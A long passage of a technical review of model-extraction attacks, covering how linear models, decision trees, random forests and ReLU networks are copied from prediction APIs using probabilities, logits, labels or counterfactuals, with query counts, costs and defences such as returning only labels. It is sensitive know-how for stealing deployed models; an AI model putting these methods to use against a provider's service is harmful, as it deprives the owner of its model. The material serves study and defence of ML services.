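Chandrasekaran and colleagues later extracted trees from labels alone. This took about 13 times as many queries as path finding on two of their four data sets (244,188 instead of 18,323 for census data), 1.5 times as many on a small flower data set, and a quarter as many on the steak data. The steak result is misleading because the extracted tree was a poor copy. They measured the copies' accuracy on test data, not their agreement with the original, but the steak copy was 73.1% accurate and the original 52.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test data.

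### Answers that point to the boundary

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would reverse it. For a refused loan, this might be an extra 2,000 in income. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such answer can reveal the whole boundary of a linear model. In the two-feature example, the nearest boundary point to (0, 0) by ordinary straight-line distance is (−0.2, 0.1). The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and the point fixes the intercept relative to them. Only the scale of the weights and intercept remains unknown, as it does when the service returns labels.

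One counterfactual thus replaces 40 labels here, and many more in higher dimensions. If the service minimises a different distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the features, the bound that Otto and colleagues prove rises from one query to d + 1.

Counterfactuals also make it possible to extract random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Path finding fails on a forest because the combined answer does not identify a single leaf. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives an algorithm that reconstructs forests exactly. On single trees, it needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. But it requires an API that returns the exact nearest counterfactual and lets the user restrict the search to a chosen region.

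Even a refusal to answer can reveal information about a model. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) considers a fraud filter that returns "review needed" for transactions close to its threshold. This stops fraudsters who already know the threshold from getting a transaction accepted just inside it, but it lets those who don't know the threshold see when a transaction is close to it. If the filter instead picks the same share of transactions for review at random, the refusals reveal nothing about the threshold.

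### The tested services and current systems

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked live services, using models that they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they recovered a classifier of handwritten digits with ten classes and 64 features in 650 queries, one per parameter. A two-class model of census data took 1,485 queries, because Amazon first sorted numeric features into bins, and the attack had to find the edges of the bins. It found them by bisection, using small jumps in the returned probability, most of which would not have changed the label. The census attack took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. On BigML, a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries when the attack used incomplete inputs and 1,722 when it did not. All of these copies matched the originals on every tested input.

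These attacks relied on the models being small and of known types. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a 530-parameter softmax model as if it were a large neural network, they used ten times as many queries and got a worse copy, with 99.5% agreement instead of 100%. *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (2017) objected that they had tested neither very large networks nor inputs with very many features, and that a deep network might take orders of magnitude more queries. The 2016 ratios therefore can't be carried over to a large language model. The 2017 paper also argued that a provider could easily spot random inputs as abnormal, even if the extractor spread them over many accounts. That objection applies to labels as well as probabilities, but an attack that needs 41 queries gives a provider much less to notice than one that needs 2,050.

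Otto and colleagues point out that banks still use linear models widely, partly because regulators want decisions that people can explain. For such a model, the equations still work as they did in 2016 if the API returns precise probabilities and the extractor knows the features.

According to Gaikwad, classifiers increasingly run as a single linear layer on top of a frozen language-model encoder, a network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers. If the encoder is public, an extractor can compute those numbers for any text, and each returned probability again gives one linear equation. If the encoder outputs 384 numbers, 385 sufficiently varied texts would be enough to recover the layer, however large the encoder is.

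Labels are harder to exploit in this setting. Bisection needs inputs at exact points between two others, and there may be no text whose encoding lies at such a point. Tramèr and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with a service that converted categories into numbers before applying a linear model. Lowd and Meek's line searches no longer worked, but adaptive retraining was about as accurate as before. Returning only labels would therefore make such a layer harder to copy, but it would not prevent copying.

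## Exact recovery of neural networks from logits and from labels

The numerical solver that recovers small neural networks from probabilities can return the wrong parameters. Since 2020, cryptographers have developed a different attack for ReLU networks. It searches for inputs at which a single hidden neuron switches on or off. The network's outputs near such an input give linear equations in that neuron's weights. The first attacks needed exact logits, but later ones recover the same weights from labels.

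### A network made of linear pieces

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called its bias. If the total is positive, the neuron is on. Otherwise, ReLU replaces the total with zero and the neuron is off. A small enough change to the network's input leaves every neuron in the same state, and while the states stay the same, each logit is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

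A larger change to the input switches some neurons on or off, which changes the weighted sum. A ReLU network therefore divides its inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula. Neighbouring regions meet at inputs where one neuron's total is exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues, like earlier researchers, call such an input a critical point in their label-only work. The slopes of the logits change there, but the logits don't jump, because a neuron with a total of zero passes on zero whether it is on or off.

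For a neuron in the first layer, the critical points are the inputs that satisfy w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = 0. They form a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane (the equivalent flat surface) if there are more. Anyone who can locate this surface knows the neuron's weights and bias, apart from their overall scale and sign.

Carlini and colleagues compare extracting a neural network to finding the key of a block cipher, which also alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones. A ReLU network is easier to attack in one respect, because it responds linearly to small changes in its input, while a good cipher scrambles its output after any change.

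### Weights from exact logits

An extractor who receives exact logits can query points along a line through the input space and plot a logit against the position on the line. The graph consists of straight segments, and the corners between them are critical points. The extractor can find a corner's exact position by extending the segments on either side until they meet.

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, and the extractor measures the difference between the two logits. The slopes of this difference in the three features are (0, 1, 0) on one side of a critical point and (2, 0, 1) on the other. Only one neuron switches at that point, so the change in slopes, (2, −1, 1), is proportional to that neuron's weights. The position of the critical point then gives the bias. If the point is (1, 1, 0), the weighted sum there, with these values as the weights, is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The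 sum plus the bias must be zero, so the bias is −1. Measuring the slopes on one side takes one query per feature, plus one for the starting point.

The unknown scale is harmless, since the next layer can absorb it, but the unknown sign is not. A neuron with weights (−2, 1, −1) and bias 1 switches at exactly the same inputs but is on where the other neuron is off. If t is the total of the first neuron, the two neurons output ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), and for every t

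ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t

The two outputs differ by a linear function, which has the same slope on both sides of the critical point. Both neurons therefore cause the same change in slope, and the extractor can't use that change to tell them apart.

The extractor needs the sign of every neuron in the first layer before recovering the second. Once the first layer is complete, the extractor can compute its outputs for any input and treat them as inputs to a shorter network that starts at the second layer. A wrong sign makes these outputs wrong. Trying every combination of signs takes up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a layer of 256 neurons.

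In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered the weights up to sign in polynomial time, but for most networks finding the signs still took exponential time. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time too. They moved the input slightly to either side of a critical point, where a neuron switches between off and on, and compared how fast the logits changed. The logits tend to change faster on the side where the neuron is on, because its output changes there. Other neurons can hide this effect at any one point, so they compared many critical points to find the sign.

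These attacks all assumed logits with 64-bit precision. Equally precise probabilities should also work, since they preserve the differences between logits. But in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) knew of no attack that had produced a functionally equivalent copy from anything less than the raw output. The earlier papers had described returning only labels as a defence.

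### The same weights from labels

An extractor who sees only labels can't detect a critical point directly. Along the same straight line, the label can stay "dog" through any number of corners in the logits. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal, and usually no neuron switches there.

The shape of the decision boundary reveals the critical points indirectly. Within one region, the difference between two logits is linear, so the boundary, where that difference is zero, is flat. Where the boundary crosses into the next region, the formula changes and the boundary bends. Carlini and colleagues call a point on a bend a dual point, because it is both on the decision boundary and a critical point of some neuron.

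To find a bend in the decision boundary, the extractor takes two inputs with different labels and bisects between them until it reaches the boundary. It then moves a short distance in a random direction and bisects again to find a second boundary point. The line through the two points runs along the boundary while the boundary stays flat. The extractor follows this line, checking the labels on either side, until it reaches the bend, where the boundary turns away from the line.

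Next, the extractor measures which way the boundary faces on each side of the bend. It steps off the boundary along one feature, then bisects along another until it returns to the boundary. The ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the slopes along those features, and repeating this for every feature gives the full direction. Finding one distance to 40 binary digits takes 40 labels, whereas exact logits give a slope with one query. For an image with 3,072 colour values, each side of each bend therefore takes about 123,000 labels, compared with about 3,000 queries with logits.

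Labels also reveal less about each bend, because they give the direction of the slopes but not their size. In the three-feature example, the extractor learns that the boundary faces along (0, 1, 0) on one side and (2, 0, 1) on the other, but either of these could stand for a longer or shorter vector. Subtracting one from the other therefore no longer gives the weights. The extractor knows only that the weights have the form

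a(0, 1, 0) + b(2, 0, 1) = (2b, a, b)

The first weight is twice the third, but the second could be anything. Suppose the same neuron causes another bend elsewhere, where the boundary is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) on one side and to (3, −1, 1) on the other. The neuron's weights must be a combination of these two vectors, so the second weight is minus the third. Only multiples of (2, −1, 1) satisfy both conditions, so two bends determine the weights up to scale, as one critical point did with logits.

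Carlini and colleagues illustrate the same step in three dimensions, where two flat pieces of the boundary meet in a line, like a fold in a sheet of paper. The neuron's critical plane contains that line but could be at any angle around it. A second fold on the same plane determines the angle.

The extractor doesn't know in advance which bends belong to the same neuron. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) take two bends, each with two direction vectors, and check whether the four vectors are linearly dependent. They are dependent if one neuron caused both bends, because its weights are then a combination of either bend's two vectors. With many features, the vectors of unrelated bends are almost never dependent. One exception is a pair of bends at the edges of the same flat piece, which share a direction vector.

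Carlini and colleagues also replaced the test for signs. They measured how far the extractor can follow the boundary in each direction from a bend before a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the target neuron is on, the inputs to later neurons change about 1.2 times as fast on average, so the next bend tends to come sooner. They took a majority vote over at least 100 bends per neuron in the first and last hidden layers, and at least 1,000 per neuron in the two layers between.

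### From four neurons to a million parameters

The label-only problem goes back to 1991, when Eric Baum gave an algorithm that provably learned networks of up to four neurons from chosen inputs and their labels. The 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues was the first to recover the parameters of ReLU networks from labels, and it handled only networks with a single output. For n neurons in k hidden layers, it takes on the order of n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps. Attacking a network with four neurons in two layers takes about 17 million steps, and attacking one with ten neurons in two layers takes about 5 × 10³⁴. Carlini and colleagues describe the number of queries the attack needs as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues' estimate of that number doubles with every added neuron.

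Carlini and colleagues presented their polynomial-time method at the Eurocrypt 2025 conference. They tested it on a network that classifies small colour photographs and has 935,370 parameters, with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They recovered the sign of every neuron, and the weights were usually accurate to 18 or more bits. Finding the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours more.

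An outsider couldn't have run this experiment as it stood, because parts of it used access to the network's internals:

- The researchers computed the directions of the boundary from the network's own parameters instead of by bisection.
- They used internal information to group the bends by neuron, and left the time for this step out of the total.
- They attacked each layer on the assumption that they had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly.

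Carlini and colleagues expected a straightforward version of the omitted grouping step to take weeks. In 2026, Chen and colleagues timed the original test on a sample of bends from the same network and estimated that grouping 100,000 bends for the first layer would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, on their machine. With a faster test that needs no extra queries, they recovered the first layer in 6.4 hours, though they still used internal access to find the bends.

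The signs were also harder to find than the original experiment suggested. When Chen and colleagues ran the 2025 sign test on a smaller network, it got some signs wrong in the deeper layers. Ito and colleagues ran the test with 50 bends per neuron, fewer than it was designed for, and it got 337 of 510 signs right, compared with about 255 from guessing.

Their own method found 506 from the same bends. It compares the neuron's weights with the direction of the boundary on each side of a bend. On the side where the neuron is on, its own weights contribute to that direction, so over many bends the angle between the weights and the boundary's direction varies more on that side. The method needs no queries beyond those used to find the bends.

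Carlini and colleagues have since added a demonstration that uses only labels. According to Ito and colleagues, its target is an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Its designers made the weights in each hidden layer orthogonal and set the biases so that each neuron is active for about half of the inputs. Both choices make the signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

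### How many more queries labels take

Two 2026 attacks on LeNet-5, a small image classifier from 1998, come closest to a matched comparison. Chen and colleagues attacked a modern version of the network using labels and compared the result with their group's separate attack using raw outputs. Both attacks recovered the network's two convolutional layers, which contain about 2,600 parameters.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image, so many neurons share the same weights. Max pooling then keeps only the largest output in each small block of neurons. This creates a second kind of switch, where one neuron replaces another as the one with the largest output in its block. The change in slope at such a switch is proportional to the difference between the two neurons' weights.

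Each neuron responds to only one patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The pattern of zeros shows which neuron or pair of neurons caused a bend, so an attack can combine bends from all over the image into a single system of equations for the kernel. Chen and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a toy layer of 36 neurons and 54 pairs whose outputs could overtake each other. An attack that matches bends neuron by neuron might need to collect 91 bends to be sure that two have the same cause.

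| | Raw outputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2^27.29 (164 million) | 2^30.96 (2.1 billion) |
| Largest error in a parameter | 2^−27.31 | 2^−36.18 |
| Running time | 42.1 hours | 12.7 hours |

The label attack used about 13 times as many queries, but it ran faster and recovered the parameters about nine binary digits more precisely. The attacks differ in method as well as output format, and their running times come from different machines. Each extra binary digit adds a step to every bisection, so at equal precision the query ratio would probably be somewhat below 13. On the other hand, an attack designed to save queries might need far fewer than 164 million with raw outputs.

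Even with raw outputs, the attack used about 64,000 queries per parameter, compared with roughly one for logistic regression. The ratio of 13 therefore compares two particular algorithms, and the ratio between the minimum numbers of queries needed could be very different.

### Whether the cost grows exponentially with depth

The label-only attack takes polynomial time only if the extractor can find bends for every neuron without too many queries. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the shape of the boundary, but considered such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that these neurons become a serious obstacle in deep networks.

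A neuron that is always off can be ignored because it contributes nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on affects every output but never causes a bend, because it never switches. A neuron that switches off for only one input in a million causes bends, but they are very rare.

To see how common such neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was on. In each layer, they found the neuron that was on least often and the one that was off least often. These lowest frequencies fell exponentially with depth.

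They also collected a million bends and counted how many each neuron caused. If a neuron is on with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Each neuron's share of the bends was roughly proportional to this probability. The number of queries needed to find the neurons that cause the fewest bends must therefore also grow exponentially with depth.

Leaving out an always-on neuron causes errors in recovering the next layer. In one test, the researchers left one such neuron in the ninth layer unrecovered and then tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks.

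The disagreement is mainly about trained networks, since neither side disputes that the attack is polynomial if every neuron switches reasonably often. The 20-layer networks are good evidence that this condition can fail, but they all shared one basic design and a narrow range of training settings, so how fast the work needed for extraction grows in other networks is still unknown.

Some of the problem would remain even with more detailed output, because a neuron that never switches doesn't produce a corner in the logits either. Ito and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues (2026), who worked with logits, also observed neurons that were almost always on. Liu and colleagues saw no need to identify these neurons individually, because the recovery of the final layer could absorb their effect.

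Ito and colleagues propose a similar remedy for labels. While a neuron stays on, it behaves linearly, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and the extractor can recover their combined effect from bends that the next layer causes. The copy then matches the original except on the rare inputs that switch the neuron off, where the two can differ, so the copy is not strictly functionally equivalent.

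### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first attack to recover trained ReLU networks with several hidden layers from labels alone. They attacked four classifiers, two for digits and two for clothing, with 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers. They recovered every neuron except those that were inactive for at least 99% of random inputs.

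The researchers spent much of their effort rejecting false matches. In deep layers, bends caused by a later neuron can pass the matching test for the current layer. The researchers checked each candidate by looking for a new place where its critical surface meets the decision boundary, since a real neuron should bend the boundary there too.

Other weights were hard to recover because the neuron feeding them was nearly always off when the target neuron switched. The researchers searched for more informative bends to recover these weights, or inferred them from the next layer.

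| Network | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.74% |

Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothes, so these percentages don't show how well the copies would do on real images.

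Nearly all the queries were used to find bends, at about 265,000 per bend. The researchers collected 20,000 bends for the shallower networks and 400,000 for the deeper ones, which accounts for the 20-fold increase in queries. This increase doesn't settle the dispute about depth, because two depths are too few to show a trend and the researchers found no always-on neurons in any of the four networks.

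The networks with four hidden layers have 13,546 parameters each. Specifying that many numbers to 20 binary digits each takes at least about 82,000 ten-class labels, and the attack used around 65,000 times as many. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the attack would cost about $530,000 for each of the shallower networks and $10.6 million for each of the deeper ones. Training a similar classifier on the same public images would cost almost nothing.

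### What the attacks assume

Every attack in this section assumes that the extractor knows the network's architecture, including the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, and can submit any real numbers as input. In part of their experiment, Carlini and colleagues used values between −5 and 5 for a network trained on colour values between 0 and 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would exclude such inputs. It would also limit bisection along one colour value to eight halvings, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels.

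The attacks also need precise arithmetic, typically 64-bit. Attacks that use logits need that precision in the logits themselves, because rounding them distorts the measured slopes. Rounding the output doesn't affect label-only attacks, but they still need the network to compute the effects of tiny input changes precisely.

Finally, the targets are small and simple. The network of 935,370 parameters classified only 52% of its test images correctly. That is close to the usual limit for a fully connected ReLU network on that task, but the best image models exceed 99%. Other cryptographers have begun to extend the logit attacks to other activation functions, including smooth ones, which have no sharp switch to find. Language models pose a more basic difficulty because their input is text, which hinders bisection as it does for a linear layer on top of a text encoder.

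## Controlled experiments: training copies of classifiers on labels or probabilities

An extractor who only wants a model that behaves like the original doesn't need the billions of queries that exact recovery takes. The usual method is to collect inputs, such as ordinary photographs from the web, send them to the API, and train a new network, called a substitute model, on the answers as if they were correct. The extractor doesn't need to know the original's architecture. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still used *Knockoff Nets*, a 2018 version of this method, as one of the two standard attacks in its experiments.

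### What a copy learns from one answer

Training adjusts the copy's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the copy's output is from the target. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the copy's probabilities for an input. If the API returns only the label y, the usual loss is

L = −log q_y

If the API returns the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the extractor can use all of them:

L = −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

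Both are forms of cross-entropy. The second reduces to the first when the original gives one class a probability of 1.

For the earlier cat picture, the original's probabilities were 0.7054 for "cat", 0.2595 for "dog" and 0.0351 for "fox". Suppose two half-trained copies give these answers:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Loss on the label | Loss on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.754 |
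| Copy B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.511 | 1.000 |

Copy B gives "fox" a higher probability than "dog", but the label loss is the same for both copies because it depends only on the probability of "cat".

The two losses also change copy B differently. A training step moves each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the copy's probability. With the label as the target, the step raises "cat" by 0.4 units and lowers "dog" by 0.1 and "fox" by 0.3. With the probabilities as the target, it raises "cat" by 0.105 and "dog" by 0.160, and lowers "fox" by 0.265. Training on the label therefore lowers "dog" when it is already too low, and only training on other pictures can correct the mistake.

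When the original model is almost certain of its answer, a copy learns little more from the probabilities than from the label. Zhu, Hu and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) that modern networks are often this certain, and that an extractor can compensate by dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature and applying softmax again. This gives exactly the probabilities that the original would have produced if it had divided its logits by that temperature. The log-probabilities differ from the logits only by an unknown constant that is the same for every class, and softmax cancels it.

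At a temperature of 10, probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001 become 0.528, 0.262 and 0.210, so the order of the unlikely classes noticeably affects training. When Zhu and colleagues copied an image classifier this way, higher temperatures made training faster and the copy more accurate, but going above 10 added little. Raising the temperature can't recover this detail from a label, or from probabilities that the API has rounded to 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00.

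### Changing only the output

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied a classifier that sorts photographs into 256 classes. They kept the architecture fixed and reduced the detail in the classifier's answers. Copies trained on probabilities rounded to two decimals were 99% as accurate as copies trained on full probabilities. Accuracy relative to the same baseline was 96% with only the top five probabilities, 91% with the top two, and between 76% and 84% with labels alone. Providing the top two probabilities instead of only the label thus recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy.

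In Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, a copy that would have been 75% accurate with full probabilities would be only 57% to 63% accurate with labels alone. The loss was about this large at every query budget they tested. They concluded that less informative answers had only a minimal effect on copying, which fits their results for rounding the probabilities or returning only the top five but understates the effect of returning only labels.

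In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) found almost no difference when they trained copies of text classifiers on the same queries with and without probabilities. The originals and copies all started from BERT, a publicly available language model. One original classified sentences as positive or negative, another identified whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, and a third answered yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. The researchers built their queries from Wikipedia text.

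Training copies on labels instead of probabilities reduced their accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Fidelity fell by 0.7 points on the first task and 1.3 on the second, and rose by 0.5 on the third. Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding probabilities is not a viable defence.

But their tasks had only two or three classes, so returning only labels withheld little information. The yes-or-no result is especially weak evidence, because the copy trained on probabilities was right only 66.8% of the time, and always giving the more common answer would have been right 62.1% of the time. The copy had learned too little for the output format to matter much.

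### Making queries without suitable data

In data-free extraction, the extractor has no data like the original's training set, so a generator network turns random numbers into images to use as queries. The most useful images are those on which the copy and the original disagree. DFME, a 2021 method, searches for them by changing an image slightly and measuring how the original's probabilities change. An API that returns only labels defeats this method, because a small change to an image rarely changes the label.

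Later methods avoided the problem by training the generator without the original. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) used the copy in place of the original and rewarded the generator for covering all the classes evenly. They needed 8 million label queries to copy a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An earlier label-only method used 4 billion and produced less accurate copies.

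*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) trained two copies at once and rewarded the generator for images on which the copies disagreed. At least one copy must differ from the original on such an image, so the original's answer is useful for training.

Neither paper's main results isolate the effect of output detail. On CIFAR-10, both papers compare 20 million queries with probabilities to 8 million with labels, and Sanyal and colleagues also used a different loss for each. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Rosenthal and colleagues used a smaller original model for their main label experiment. Matched comparisons are still possible because Rosenthal and colleagues also report a CIFAR-10 run with probabilities at 8 million queries and a CIFAR-100 run with labels against the larger original. On CIFAR-100, using the same original widens the gap between probabilities and labels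 from 7 points to 11.

*Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* replaces the custom generator with Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. The extractor makes 200,000 images from text prompts and trains the copy on them before sending any queries. The table gives a range for the paper's label results because they cover five architectures for the copy.

| Experiment | Classes | Queries | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy with labels | Matched? |
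|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, sentiment | 2 | 67,349 | 91.4% | 91.3% | Yes |
| Krishna and colleagues, yes-or-no questions | 2 | 9,427 | 66.8% | 66.0% | Yes |
| Krishna and colleagues, sentence pairs | 3 | 392,702 | 77.8% | 77.1% | Yes |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 million | 93.4% | 87.9% | Yes |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 million | 69.5% | 58.7% | Yes |
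| Orekondy and colleagues, photographs | 256 | Several budgets | Set to 100 | 76 to 84 | Yes |
| *Explore the Vulnerability*, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 88.8% | 80.4–84.4% | Except perhaps the copy's architecture |
| *Explore the Vulnerability*, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 150,000 | 72.3% | 57.6–60.5% | Except perhaps the copy's architecture |
| Sanyal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, artificial images | 10 | 20 million / 8 million | 91.2% | 84.5% | No |
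| Sanyal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, photographs of other classes | 10 | 20 million / 8 million | 94.0% | 92.1% | No |

In the matched and nearly matched rows, the gap is under 1 point with two or three classes, 4 to 8 points with ten, and 11 to 15 points with a hundred. This makes sense because a label leaves out more information when more classes could have scored nearly as high. But the tasks with few classes also all use text and copies that started from BERT, so the number of classes may not fully explain the pattern.

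In the unmatched results from Sanyal and colleagues, the gap was 6.7 points when the generator learned from artificial pictures of simple shapes and 1.9 points when it learned from photographs of 40 unrelated classes. Both gaps include the same difference in budget and loss, so the photographs probably account for most of the drop.

### When the extractor has the right data

If the extractor has data like the original model's training set, probabilities may add almost nothing to what it gains from labels. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated extractor a random share of the original's training inputs. They trained one copy on the original's probabilities, one on its labels, and one on the correct labels from the data set. All three were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed, so the original's only use to the extractor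 was to label the inputs.

The amount of training data the extractor had mattered far more. On CIFAR-10, where the original was 95.5% accurate, an extractor with a tenth of the training images made a copy that was 79.2% accurate, and one with half of them made a copy that was 92.1% accurate. Extra queries with other kinds of images improved the result by up to 50% for an extractor with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of them. Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to training data matters more than how the extractor chooses queries.

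The researchers also modified the original model to give consistent but false answers to inputs it was unsure about. Extra queries with unrelated images then improved the copy much less, and sometimes made it worse. The effect was weaker for some of the text queries, which were closer to the original's training data.

The design of the experiment with three kinds of answer makes a finding of no difference more likely. Networks tend to be almost certain about the examples they trained on, so their probabilities for those examples are nearly the same as labels. Shafran and colleagues found that probabilities helped when the extractor had little of the training data and made up the rest of its queries from very different inputs. Orekondy and colleagues and the data-free researchers worked under conditions closer to these, which may explain much of the disagreement.

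Better training might also get more out of nearly certain answers. Zhu and colleagues compared methods using 50,000 queries drawn from the same kind of data as the original model's training set. The Knockoff Nets method produced a copy that was 91.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, while a version of their own method that relied mainly on temperature scaling reached 94.1%. Accuracy rose to 95.5%, slightly above the original's 95.0%, when they also trained on lower-resolution images for most of the run. They did not train copies on labels alone, so the results don't show how much less accurate those would have been.

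### How much the method matters

Zhu and colleagues' full method, E³, produced a copy that was 94.37% accurate on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 queries and none of the original's training data. When they ran DFME, the older data-free method, it reached 40.61% with 20 million queries. Both methods used full probabilities, so the whole difference comes from the training method and the choice of images.

The comparison probably makes DFME look worse than it is. Sanyal et al. and Rosenthal et al. both cite the 88.10% that DFME's developers reported for 20 million queries. That result was for a larger original, a ResNet-34, and Zhu et al. got only 31.18% when they used DFME on a ResNet-34. But E³'s accuracy was still about 6 points above the reported 88.10%, and it used 1/200 as many queries.

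E³ is also "data-free" only in that it uses none of the original's data. Its queries are photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, chosen with a preference for classes whose names resemble the original's. Choosing ImageNet images at random would have lowered its score by only 0.37 points, which suggests that this selection was not the main reason for its success. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, as CIFAR-10 does. An extractor copying a classifier of medical scans might find no public collection nearly as suitable.

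In the Stable Diffusion experiments, the initial training on generated images affected accuracy more than the detail in the output did. With 5,000 label queries, skipping that training reduced accuracy by 34 points, from 81.8% to 47.9%. Replacing labels with probabilities gained about 7 points. On one small set of ImageNet classes, the copy reached 83.6% with probabilities from 30 queries. The copy can't have learned much from so few answers, so most of its ability must have come from the generated images and their prompts.

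Better methods also change whether copying is worthwhile. Shafran and colleagues estimated that a commercial service would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. They argued that an attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper than labeling only if each query cost less than $0.00012. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image-recognition APIs at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. At those prices, 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000, but the 100,000 queries that E³ used would cost $100 to $200.

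### Why the published gaps are hard to compare

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. It reports that every paper comparing labels with probabilities found that probabilities gave better copies. The papers agree much less on how much better. In the review's table, only ten papers used both kinds of output, and only two of those measured fidelity, so most of the evidence concerns accuracy.

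*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers, found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. Some extractors had data from the original model's training distribution, while others had related data, unrelated data or none. Query budgets ranged from under 10,000 to over a million. Some copies had the same architecture as the original, and the reviewers argue that earlier work had overlooked the advantage of starting from a pretrained network. Few papers stated what they assumed the extractor knew, so the reviewers mostly had to infer it from the experiments.

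The original's accuracy also affects fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues ran 180 label-only attack set-ups against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with at most 45,000 queries per attack. Copies matched the originals much more often where the originals were right than where they were wrong, so a more accurate original allowed higher fidelity. Two papers may therefore report different fidelity partly because their originals differed in accuracy.

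Even a matched comparison depends on training choices that can favour one kind of output. Rosenthal and colleagues turned an eighth of their generated images grey, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points for copies trained on labels but only 0.1 points for copies trained on probabilities. Without this step, the gap between the two on CIFAR-10 would have been 7.7 points instead of 5.4.

### How many labels make up for hidden probabilities

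Some of the experiments allow a rough estimate of how many extra queries an extractor needs to close the accuracy gap, which a comparison at a fixed budget doesn't show. On sentence pairs, Krishna and colleagues got 75.9% accuracy with probabilities from half their query budget and 77.8% from the full budget. The full budget with only labels gave 77.1%, so the extractor needed less than twice as many queries to make up for the hidden probabilities.

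Rosenthal and colleagues reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 after about 3.1 million queries with probabilities. With labels, they reached 87.9% after 8 million queries, about 2.5 times as many. The true ratio may be higher, because they set the learning rate in the probability run for 20 million queries, and a run planned for fewer might have reached 88.1% sooner.

The ratio can also be far larger. In the Stable Diffusion experiments, raising the budget from 10,000 to 200,000 queries, apparently with labels, increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 84.2% to 87.8%. With probabilities, 5,000 queries gave 88.8%, so matching that with labels would take more than 40 times as many queries. Reaching 84% would take only about 10,000 labels.

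At $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, 5,000 queries cost $5 to $10 and 200,000 cost $200 to $400. Hiding probabilities would therefore make this copy much more expensive, but still cheap for anyone with a commercial reason to make it.

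## Rounding, truncating and adding noise to scores

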